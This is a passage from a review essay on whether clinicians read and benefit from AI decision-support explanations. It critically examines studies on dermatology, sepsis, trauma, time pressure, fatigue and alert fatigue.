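That may well be true, but the study is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Without the AI, the doctors' first answer was right for only 11.5 percent of the photographs, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would look unaffected. The researchers also labelled people "deferential" if they never got an answer right when the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would get two such photographs wrong 78 percent of the time, and so would usually be labelled deferential. Medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps, though part of that comparison uses the same label.

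Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. They improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points compared with 17.7 with text, but the study doesn't show that text made them do worse, because the interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better.

The text explanations did seem to help doctors judge whether their own answers were right. With GPT-4V's explanations, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. A doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so an explanation could be useful even if it doesn't change her diagnosis.

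Whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may also matter. When they saw it first, the share labelled deferential rose most with text, by 19 points. The researchers assigned the order at random, so the problem with the label affects both groups and the comparison is fairer. But the 153 doctors were split among eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so 19 points is only three or four people.

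### Cited sources

Language-model assistants can also cite sources, which should make their claims easier to check. If an assistant says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and quotes the sentence from the manufacturer's label, the doctor can check the claim easily. If it only gives a link, she has to open the page and find the sentence, which takes longer. The source may also support a general statement without showing whether it applies to her patient. For example, a guideline on fluids in sepsis may be correct but still be bad advice for someone with a leaky heart valve.

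Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a link to check it. Those people weren't clinicians, and most of them probably had little to lose from a wrong answer, so the figure is weak evidence of what a doctor choosing a dose would do. Still, it suggests that designers shouldn't count a citation as a check unless they have records of people opening it. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether doctors open sources, because its explanations described what was visible in the photograph.

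### Unread or uninformative?

An explanation can fail because nobody reads it or because it contains nothing useful, and a study that records only the final decision can't distinguish the two.

| Study | Participants | AI system | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | 86 intensive-care doctors | AI Clinician, trained on records from 2001 to 2012 | Doses and total time |
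| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | 19 intensive-care doctors | None, researchers wrote the advice | Gaze, blinking and doses |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Image models, tested in 2022 and 2023 | Diagnoses |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care doctors, 320 medical students and 623 lay people | Image classifiers, with text from GPT-4V (2023) | Diagnoses and confidence |

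Only the gaze study measured engagement with the explanations, but those explanations couldn't expose the error. The studies with known diagnoses didn't record whether anyone looked at the explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found only two that showed explanations to clinical users. Neither tested whether those users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

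Researchers could test this view by making clinicians read the explanations. They could give one group a biased model's predictions alone and another group the same predictions with explanations, unlimited time, and a question about each explanation that nobody could answer without studying it. If the second group accepted just as many wrong diagnoses as the first, the explanations would be the problem. If it accepted far fewer, the explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' trial may have been adequate, and clinicians may just not have used them.

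### Explanations that do expose errors

Some clinical explanations make the answer easier to check than a heat map does. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for the features dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names each feature and outlines where it found it, so a dermatologist can check whether the feature is there. If the system lists only two features and one is missing, the diagnosis does not meet the system's own rule, although the patient may still have melanoma.

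In that study, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions without AI, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with its explanations as well. The explanations mostly improved how clinicians felt about the diagnoses. In a later study, however, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with a standard AI that gave none, on a measure that counts melanomas and harmless moles equally. The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found more fixations when the lesion was complex or when the dermatologist and the AI disagreed.

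This counts against the claim that clinical explanations never help, but it doesn't prove that dermatologists used them to catch errors. Average accuracy also rises if dermatologists become more willing to follow an AI that is usually right. Their accuracy on just the cases where the AI was wrong would be better evidence.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) points out that whether people adopt an AI's recommendation doesn't show whether they went back to the original image. It reports that explanations people could verify supported this kind of checking when they read chest X-rays. Fok and Weld would want a good explanation to encourage people to go back to the X-ray, though someone can look again and still miss the error.

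Whether an explanation can be checked also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld say that people need enough knowledge of the task to recognise a correct answer. To a lay person, "irregular border" sounds worrying, but they have no way to check it. A dermatologist can compare the border with hundreds she has seen, and may decide that it is ordinary. So a claim that most explanations are useless for checking should specify the reader, and the trials with online workers probably understate how useful explanations are to specialists.

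Designers could also explain the alternatives to the suggested answer. Fok and Weld consider the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the reader would still have to find the other two paths. Showing all three would let the reader compare their lengths. The clinical equivalent is to show the expected results of several treatments side by side. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of how heart specialists view AI explanations, describes earlier research on sepsis in which clinicians found comparisons of alternative treatments particularly persuasive.

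But a treatment comparison is harder to check than a set of paths. If the system predicts that 20 percent of patients like this one would die with more fluid and 26 percent with more noradrenaline, the doctor can see which number is lower, but she can't tell from the screen whether the treatments caused the difference. The numbers come from past patients, and doctors may have given more noradrenaline to the ones who were already sicker.

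## Time pressure and case difficulty

A doctor who weighs effort against benefit should read an explanation on a quiet afternoon and skip the same one when three ambulances arrive together. In the first example of the formula, an explanation was worth up to 76 seconds of her time. If other patients are waiting and each minute is twice as valuable, the threshold halves to 38 seconds. She would then skip a one-minute explanation and, if working out the dose herself would take ten minutes, accept the AI's dose.

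Difficulty has two opposing effects on the threshold. The AI probably makes more mistakes on hard cases, which makes checking more worthwhile. If its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, the threshold rises to 187 seconds. But those mistakes are probably also harder to spot. If the doctor catches only 30 percent of them instead of 60, the threshold drops back to 79 seconds, almost where it started. The cost-benefit view therefore can't predict whether doctors will read more in hard cases until somebody measures how well they can check them.

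The other two views lead to different expectations about time pressure. If habit determines whether doctors read explanations, a doctor who has learned to hurry should keep hurrying after the pressure lifts. If explanations contain nothing to check, pressure may stop her from reading them, but skipping them won't make her accept more wrong doses.

### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online workers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might call for tranquillisers if the alien had a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and the worker had to deduce the low blood pressure from another rule. The AI's explanation supplied this intermediate step. Workers could confirm the step quickly, which made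 the explanation more like the line in the maze than a heat map.

An alien could have two medicines that worked, and the better one accounted for more of the symptoms. The explanation could confirm that a medicine worked, but not that it was the better of the two. The AI recommended the better medicine 60 percent of the time, the poorer one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. The researchers counted accepting the poorer or the wrong medicine as overreliance.

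In the larger of their two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. One timer counted down the session, and the other gave a "recommended" 60 seconds per alien, its digits turning orange and then red. The scores in the table award a full point for the better medicine and half a point for the poorer one.

| | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Seconds per alien | Average score |
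|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice shown first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| A random mixture of the three | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

Timers clearly raised overreliance when people saw the advice before answering. When people had to answer first, the rise was smaller, and the researchers call it marginal. The cost-benefit view predicts this difference, since accepting advice saves little work once people have their own answer.

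The mixture group, who saw advice on only some puzzles, fits less well. They also hurried, but their overreliance didn't rise. Swaroop and colleagues found that this group relied heavily on the advice even without timers. They suggest that time pressure could therefore add little to that reliance, which may be right but is an extra assumption.

Workers who saw advice first benefited from hurrying. At those speeds, they would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them, for total scores of about 12 and 22. That gain far outweighs a few more poor answers. Treating one more patient well doesn't undo a dangerous dose given to the last one, so a doctor can't trade accuracy for speed as freely.

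The timers also had a large effect even though they carried no penalty and didn't change pay. Everybody earned $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group, and the session lasted 20 minutes with or without a timer. Someone weighing only real gains therefore had as much reason to hurry without one. Defenders of the cost-benefit view can reply that people also weigh discomfort, and a red clock is unpleasant.

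The other experiment somewhat supports the habit view. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first was 56 percent with timers and 51 percent without, not a significant difference. One reason seems to be that people who had worked with a timer stayed fast without one. Those who began without timers were much quicker in their second untimed shift, after a timed one. The researchers think they had learned a quick way of working and kept it. Practice could also explain the speedup, because people get faster at a new puzzle and the experiment had no group that worked only without timers.

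Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw the AI's answer first relied more on their own knowledge when they had longer to decide. In another, people gave their own answer first, and those with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. In both, people with less time stayed closer to whichever answer came first. Psychologists call this anchoring, meaning that people start from the first answer they meet and adjust too little. Keeping that answer also takes the least effort, so the result fits the cost-benefit view too.

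All the workers with an AI got explanations, but nobody recorded whether they read them. Time pressure made people faster and, when the AI's advice came first, more likely to accept it. They may have been skipping the explanations, or they may only have been spending less time on the rules.

### Emergency decisions about injured children

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians whose work involves hurried decisions. They came from surgery, emergency medicine and critical care, and most were still in training. Each listened to 12 cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The spoken report for each case lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds after it ended.

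Participants had no AI in three of the cases. In another three, a screen collected the findings as the speaker mentioned them and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, the screen also added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision when the report ended. The collected findings served as an explanation, and one physician who helped with the design described them as a way to "peek under the hood of the model". The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

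The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with findings and recommendations as without AI (interval 1.2 to 2.7). With findings alone, they were about 1.3 times as high (0.8 to 2.0), which is consistent with no effect. Neither display slowed the clinicians.

The clinicians often didn't use the recommendations, so this result may be less encouraging for advice in emergencies than it looks. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved to the next case before it appeared. They still had time left when they did this, and time ran out in only eight of all 816 decisions.

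When the clinicians did wait, they seldom changed their minds. They corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers contradicted by correct recommendations, and gave up two of the 31 right answers contradicted by wrong ones. They may have been more willing to change when the AI was right, but with so few changes the difference could be due to chance. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 75 percent of the time. They were actually right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 56 percent without AI.

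Fifteen corrections in 408 decisions add less than four percentage points, so they can't explain most of that improvement. Some of the rest may come from clinicians who waited for the recommendation before answering. But in these cases, answers that clinicians settled on during the spoken report, before any recommendation appeared, were right 64 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent with the findings-only display, which looked the same up to that point, so part of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the recommendations.

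Everyone in this experiment worked under time pressure, so it can't show what effect time pressure had. It does show that the advice came too late, since about half of the first answers came after the ambulance report and first vital signs but before the physical examination results. A recommendation made after all the findings are in reaches a doctor who has already decided, while an earlier one is based on less information and will more often be wrong.

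The puzzle workers under pressure accepted too much bad advice, while the trauma clinicians mostly didn't use good advice. Both groups tended to keep whichever answer came first. Whether doctors under pressure rely on advice too much or too little may therefore depend on when the suggestion appears, so a hospital that wants to predict the effect of pressure should look at that timing.

### Explanations that make a case feel harder

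Explanations can also change how difficult a case seems. In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues had 24 intensive-care clinicians each treat four patients with sepsis. For one patient, they had no AI. For the other three, they saw in turn a bare recommendation, one with a list of weighted features, and one with a chart ranking five possible treatments. After each decision, they rated the difficulty of the case from 1 to 7.

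Clinicians rated cases about 1.1 points harder with the treatment chart than without AI (interval 0.5 to 1.7). They rated cases about 0.8 points harder with the feature list, but that difference wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The patients came in random order, so the chart wasn't systematically paired with sicker patients. However, the displays always came in the same order, with the chart last, and people may rate any fourth case as harder than the first. The researchers had also picked moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done, so there was more to explain than usual.

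The researchers think the explanations made clinicians consider more factors, and clinicians' comments while working support this. One had assumed that the AI was relying on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, but found that the chart pointed to a kidney test instead. "You spend a little bit more mental energy thinking about that," the clinician said. The formula includes only the time it takes to read an explanation, but clinicians also spend time thinking about a puzzling one.

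The extra thought didn't make the clinicians agree with the AI more. They chose the recommended treatment about 42 percent of the time with every version of the advice. When they couldn't see the advice, 33 percent of their decisions matched it by coincidence. Seven clinicians never let the AI influence a decision, so they gained nothing from the effort of reading its advice, and some of them became less confident in their decisions.

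Some clinicians did use the advice differently when a case felt hard. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and accepted it mainly when they were unsure. One felt "ambivalent" about a patient and concluded, "We can do what the AI recommends." This clinician treated the difficulty as a reason to accept the suggestion and showed no sign of checking it first. That may be reasonable, because an unsure doctor may also be unable to tell whether the AI is right. But designers who add explanations for hard cases hope clinicians will check the advice before accepting it.

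The twelve clinicians who negotiated with the AI also considered how sick the patient was, and were more open to a surprising recommendation when the patient seemed stable than when the patient was getting worse. A wrong dose could do more harm to a patient who is getting worse, which under the formula could justify more checking, but there is also less time to check. The study can't show which of these mattered, or whether the clinicians just trusted themselves more in an emergency.

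One senior doctor said that when he and the AI agreed on the general plan, he was willing to take its figure for the amount of fluid, because that was "one less decision that I have to tax myself or burden myself with".

### Who wants explanations?

Clinicians tend to say explanations are for hard cases and junior staff. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning. Six said the need for an explanation depends on how complicated the patient or the decision is. One nurse thought moving a patient to another bed needed less explanation than a case of pneumonia that might be another lung disease.

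The evidence about junior staff is weaker. Only two of the 14 raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three of the people interviewed were junior. The nurse quoted on this point had more than 20 years' experience, so her view that junior staff are "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people" is a senior clinician's opinion of what juniors need.

Rahman and colleagues also infer that explanations would matter less as clinicians got used to a tool, because eleven participants said that repeated use and good results would build their trust. The researchers didn't observe this change. They interviewed each participant once, for up to an hour, and none of the participants was using an AI-driven tool at work. If explanations did come to matter less, that would fit the habit view, and it would also fit the cost-benefit view if the tool proved accurate.

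The study is more convincing about what an alert is for. The researchers showed clinicians two explanations of the same warning, each listing different factors. Most didn't mind as long as the warning was correct. One experienced nurse said she would probably always take a warning seriously, even if the explanation wasn't great, because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

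This makes sense on the cost-benefit view. An explanation is worth reading only if it might change what the doctor does next. If she is going to the bedside anyway, it can at most tell her where to look first. But she might refuse a recommended dose, so an explanation could change her decision. However, every warning in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians had no chance to dismiss a false alarm because its explanation looked strange. On a ward with many false alarms, identifying them might be the main reason to read explanations.

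### Who looks at them?

Under the formula, experts have a reason to read explanations more than juniors do, because they are more likely to catch an error. But experts can also work out many cases quickly on their own, which makes the explanations less useful to them.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) recorded what clinicians did on the screen. They tested AICare, a system that Chinese hospitals use for kidney patients and pregnant women. It plots a patient's risk over time, lists the features that contributed to that risk, and adds a summary from a language model. Sixteen clinicians each judged ten patients, five with AICare and five with a plain table of the same records. The kidney specialists estimated a dialysis patient's chance of dying within a year, and the obstetric doctors estimated the risk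 of premature birth.

The researchers had usable screen recordings of nine senior clinicians and three junior ones. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors, paged through the feature list about twice as often, and moved between the past trend and the current values about four times as often. Seniors took 132 seconds per patient with AICare and 114 without it. Juniors took 75 seconds with it and 111 without. Neither group's difference was significant.

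If this is right, it is nearly the opposite of what the Australian interviews suggested. The experts did most of the checking, while the juniors, who supposedly need explanations most, looked at them least. Zhu and colleagues think the experts were testing the AI's logic and the juniors were using its summary to structure their own thinking. Some of the experts' extra looking may have been due to confusion, though, since one chief physician spent a long time on the charts and complained that they were cluttered.

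The paper's count of junior participants also conflicts with its table of participants. It defines juniors as people with no more than five years' experience and reports three among the eight participants from one hospital, but the table lists only one person there with so little experience. The reported group sizes add up if the researchers counted two nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience as junior. In that case, the recordings compare nine senior doctors with one junior doctor and two nurses, and training or role could explain the difference just as well as experience.

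Other studies don't show a simple effect of seniority. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study, the two clinicians who always took some of the AI's advice were both senior doctors, while one of those who always ignored it had less than a year's experience in intensive care. In the trauma experiment, a surgical trainee told Mastrianni and colleagues that going against the AI might frighten a junior doctor, who would assume that its makers had trained it on the best standard. Another trainee expected to be able to go against it, because doctors already learn to disagree with test results. Both were guessing about behaviour on a real ward.

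### When a hard case feels easy

A doctor can respond only to the difficulty she notices. If a hard case looks routine, she will overestimate both the AI's chance of being right and her own, and will skip an explanation she ought to read.

The trauma cases show how large the gap can be. Mastrianni and colleagues chose them because a statistical model had rated the child's need for a transfusion or surgery as borderline. Clinicians without AI answered only 56 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly, little better than chance. Yet clinicians often answered before they had heard all the findings, and changed their first answer in only 11 percent of decisions. The researchers didn't ask how confident they were, so some may have known they were guessing. But people who know they are guessing usually have a reason to wait for more information, at least when it is less than a minute away.

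The researchers also made the AI's recommendations wrong only on borderline decisions. If those decisions were spread evenly across the displays, the AI was right on about 60 percent of them and on all the others. With the other numbers from the first example, an explanation would be worth nearly seven minutes for a borderline decision and nothing for any other. A doctor who could tell which decisions were borderline would know when to read the explanation, but the clinicians knew only that the system sometimes made mistakes.

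Swaroop and colleagues deliberately made easy and hard puzzles look alike, so people couldn't easily tell which were hard. Among people under time pressure who tended to overrely on the AI, average scores on hard puzzles were 55 percent when the advice came first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles the order made little difference. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that answering first helps most when people can't tell beforehand that a problem is hard.

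An AI can also make a case feel easier without improving the answer. Clinicians who used AICare reported less mental work and more confidence, and the drop in mental work was significant among juniors analysed separately. At the one hospital where Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy, juniors got 9 of 15 judgements right with AICare and 11 of 15 without it, while seniors got 20 of 25 right with it and 14 of 25 without. Neither difference is significant, and the juniors' difference of two judgements could easily be luck. But these results give no evidence that juniors found the work easier because they understood the patients better.

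Explanations made cases feel easier in the Chinese study and harder in the sepsis study, most likely because the two studies differed in what clinicians saw without the AI. Sivaraman and colleagues gave everyone clear charts of the patient's history, so the explanations only added to the reading. Zhu and colleagues compared AICare with a plain table, so the system also saved clinicians the work of spotting trends. Much of the benefit could have come from AICare's charts, which a hospital could provide without any AI.

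None of this refutes the cost-benefit view, but it makes the view harder to apply. The view correctly suggests that people in a hurry will take the answer that requires the least effort, and it can explain why experts might read more than juniors. But a case's difficulty alone isn't enough to predict what a doctor will do, because that depends on whether she notices the difficulty and thinks she could catch a mistake. A system could help her notice it by marking cases where its own estimate is borderline. It would still miss cases where the model is wrong with high confidence, and those would look easy to the doctor as well.

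## Fatigue

A doctor at the end of a night shift may skip an explanation even when no other patient is waiting. The obvious reason is fatigue, but "fatigue" can mean at least four things, which affect different parts of the reading-threshold formula.

Tiredness from long hours makes a doctor worse at spotting mistakes and makes effort more unpleasant. Loss of vigilance comes from watching for something rare, such as a wrong dose among hundreds of right ones, and can affect even someone who slept well. Decision fatigue is the idea that people choose the easier option or choose worse after making many decisions. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to repeated warnings. It may not involve tiredness, since a doctor can learn that most warnings are useless.

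The table applies each kind to the first example, where an explanation was worth up to 76 seconds. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Kind of fatigue | Change in the formula | Reading threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | Checking catches 40 percent of errors instead of 60 | 40 seconds |
| Long hours, with effort also feeling half as costly again | Both changes | 26 seconds |
| Loss of vigilance | Checking catches fewer errors, but may also spoil fewer right doses | Could fall or rise |
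| Decision fatigue | Effort feels half as costly again | 50 seconds |
| Alert fatigue | She expects checking to catch only 30 percent of errors | 22 seconds |

Tiredness also affects the doctor's own work. In the easy case from the earlier example, she did best by working out the dose herself. If tiredness makes that work feel 50 percent harder and raises her error rate from 2 percent to more than 5 percent, she does better to accept the AI's dose without reading the explanation. A tired doctor could therefore be right to rely on the AI more.

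### Long hours

Much of the evidence on long hours comes from radiologists, because other people can check their readings afterwards. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures before and after a day's work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852. When another group looked for lumps on chest scans, accuracy fell from 79 to 75 percent among trainees but did not fall among senior radiologists. Working overnight had a larger effect. Twelve radiologists scored 0.926 during the day and 0.806 the morning after a night shift.

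Results from ordinary practice are more mixed. Ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours made major errors in 2 percent of their reports in the last two hours and 1 percent earlier. But *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites rates of 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, emergency reports needed slightly fewer corrections at night than by day, though the difference wasn't significant. Those radiologists produced 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and their hospital gave them 24 hours' rest before a night shift.

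A drop from catching 60 percent of errors to catching 40 percent therefore looks too pessimistic for the end of an ordinary day, though perhaps not for the morning after a night on call. None of these studies tested whether fatigue made radiologists worse at checking an AI's explanation. It might affect that more than reading scans, because they have practised reading scans for years, or it might affect it less if the explanation points to the right place.

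### Loss of vigilance

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Checking a very accurate AI seems like a similar job, because nearly all of its output is correct.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a study of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The specialists worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks. Over a session, their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.7 percent to 3.2 percent, but the researchers found no significant fall in the number of cancers detected.

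Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no loss of vigilance, but their results are also consistent with a small one. Their estimate implies that the odds of detecting a cancer were about 4 percent lower after 100 women, with an interval from 11 percent lower to 2 percent higher. An earlier Norwegian study found a 5 percent fall over the first 100 cases, which they describe as some evidence of lost vigilance. The two studies may well have measured the same effect.

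In both countries, false alarms fell by much more than detected cancers did. If a doctor checking doses changed in the same way, catching 4 percent fewer errors but wrongly changing a fifth fewer correct doses, her reading threshold would rise only from 76 to 78 seconds. Hours of similar cases may make people quicker to decide that nothing is wrong. This does little harm if most of their doubts were mistaken, but it would do more where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

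### The dispute over decision fatigue

Many studies have found that doctors decide differently later in the day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) lists several in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics or opioid painkillers as the day went on. It also cites an orthopaedic clinic that scheduled about 40 percent of the first patients in a half-day shift for surgery, but about 20 percent of the last.

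Fatigue is hard to isolate because the mix of patients also changes during the day. Those who come in late may be sicker, or the clinic may have booked the simple cases last. Researchers can also choose after the fact which change in behaviour counts as fatigue, since more prescriptions and fewer operations can both be described as the easier choice.

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with data from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. They fixed their predictions and analysis before they got access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own usual rating for that type of call, and would rate calls as more urgent on average, because sending someone to be seen is safer than asking more questions.

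Nurses gave the top rating to about 15 percent of calls at eight in the morning and 21 percent at midnight. The difference could reflect decision fatigue, or people may only call at midnight if the problem is serious. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared nurses who took calls during the same afternoon hours. Nurses finishing a morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those starting an afternoon shift had worked about half an hour and taken four. Calls reached the nurses in a nearly random order. A second comparison used calls just before and just after a break.

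| Comparison | Odds of choosing the usual rating | Difference in urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of one shift against start of the next | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) | +0.05 (−0.002 to +0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to +0.02) |

Decision fatigue would produce odds above 1 and differences in urgency above zero. The results are slightly in that direction for the shift comparison and in the opposite direction for the break comparison.

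The study had 231,076 calls, but the shift comparison used at most 9,648 of them and the break comparison at most 3,794. These samples were still large enough for the study's purpose, which was to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, half the size of the one at the orthopaedic clinic. The intervals for urgency exclude effects that large, but they don't exclude an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, or a rise of nearly five percentage points in how often nurses chose their usual rating.

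Andersson and colleagues also report that the data favour no effect by more than 22 to 1 in all four tests. That overstates the evidence on urgency in the shift comparison. The ratio depends on how large an effect one expects if fatigue matters, and their analysis allowed for effects of ten points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the expected range is that wide, any small effect looks like none. With the narrower range they had used to plan the study, the same result would favour no effect by only about 3 to 1.

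The study also didn't measure whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse could rate some callers too high and others too low without changing the average. The study is therefore weak evidence about how many errors a tired person catches, and better evidence about whether tired people take shortcuts. Andersson and colleagues model fatigue as an increase in the effort that information requires, as the cost-benefit view would. On that model, six hours of calls don't seem to have made thinking much more effortful, or else the nurses' training and standard questions kept them from taking shortcuts.

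These nurses had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* cites a survey in which 77 percent of British general practitioners took no breaks during clinic sessions, so the result may not apply to those doctors.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and in published studies clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost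 none of the drug alerts.

In one study, acceptance of reminders was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. It was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The researchers describe this as clinicians becoming less likely to accept alerts as they received more. But the analysis mostly compares different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may have sicker patients or work differently. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which overload alone doesn't explain.

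The number of visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This doesn't rule out an effect of tiredness, because a yearly total doesn't show how tired a clinician was at a particular time.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert and stop noticing it. Only one of the six new reminders they followed showed an early peak followed by a drop. This reminder was for flu vaccination, which many patients have already had by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and they cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

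The best explanation of these results may be that clinicians learn which alerts are worth their time. They overrode 88 percent of a reminder's repeats when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. This could be habit, but a reminder that didn't apply to a patient in March probably doesn't apply in June either. In another study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Some of the hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said poor alerts caused them no fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.

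Ignoring alerts can be sensible, but staff may miss one that matters. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms and sometimes switching them off.

Alert fatigue leads to underreliance, because a doctor who dismisses an alert unread rejects the computer's advice. Inattention to explanations could lead to overreliance, since doctors who skip the explanation will often still accept the advice. An override also doesn't show that the alert went unread, because many overrides are justified.

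### Do tired clinicians read explanations less?

No published study appears to have measured whether tired clinicians skip AI explanations. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, write that detailed explanations can cause "explanation fatigue" and push people towards automation bias, but they synthesise other research and report no measurements of their own. The claim that tired clinicians skip explanations is inferred from studies of alerts and vigilance. This inference is reasonable for a doctor who has been up all night but weaker for one in the seventh hour of a day shift, given the Swedish results.

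A decline in engagement during an experiment isn't necessarily caused by fatigue. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people saw which recognisable features a model predicted were present, and could change those predictions. Both experts and lay people made fewer changes as they went on. But when the model had got a feature wrong, lay people kept making about two changes per case. Tired people would presumably have left more of the wrong features unchanged, so the lay people had more likely learned when changes were worth making.

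The Swedish advice line would be a good place to study this question. Its nurses use a decision-support system on every call, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it. With usage records, researchers could compare what nurses finishing a shift open with what nurses starting the next one open, while both groups are taking the same kinds of calls. If nurses weigh effort against benefit, the tired ones should stop reading long explanations first and keep reading short ones. Length should matter much less if nurses read or skip explanations out of habit.

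### Explanations that tire people

Explanations could also cause fatigue, because they add reading to every case. A doctor who gets 100 suggestions, each with a one-minute explanation, has 100 more minutes of reading.

Experiments haven't found that explanations slow clinicians much, possibly because clinicians don't read them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians took 17.2 seconds to estimate the age of a pregnancy from an image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, which isn't a significant difference. Experiments like this one are too short to show fatigue from explanations, which would build up over weeks.

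Designers could show explanations only when the doctor asks, but the risk is that few will ask. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians, and seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), an eye-tracking study of a learning program, only 6 of 14 users opened an explanation when they had to request it. Per user, those six gave its first page about as much attention as 16 other users who saw it automatically. Averaged over everyone in each group, the automatic display therefore got more than twice as much attention, and nothing suggests that the users who saw it automatically ignored it. A tired doctor may be especially unlikely to make the extra click.

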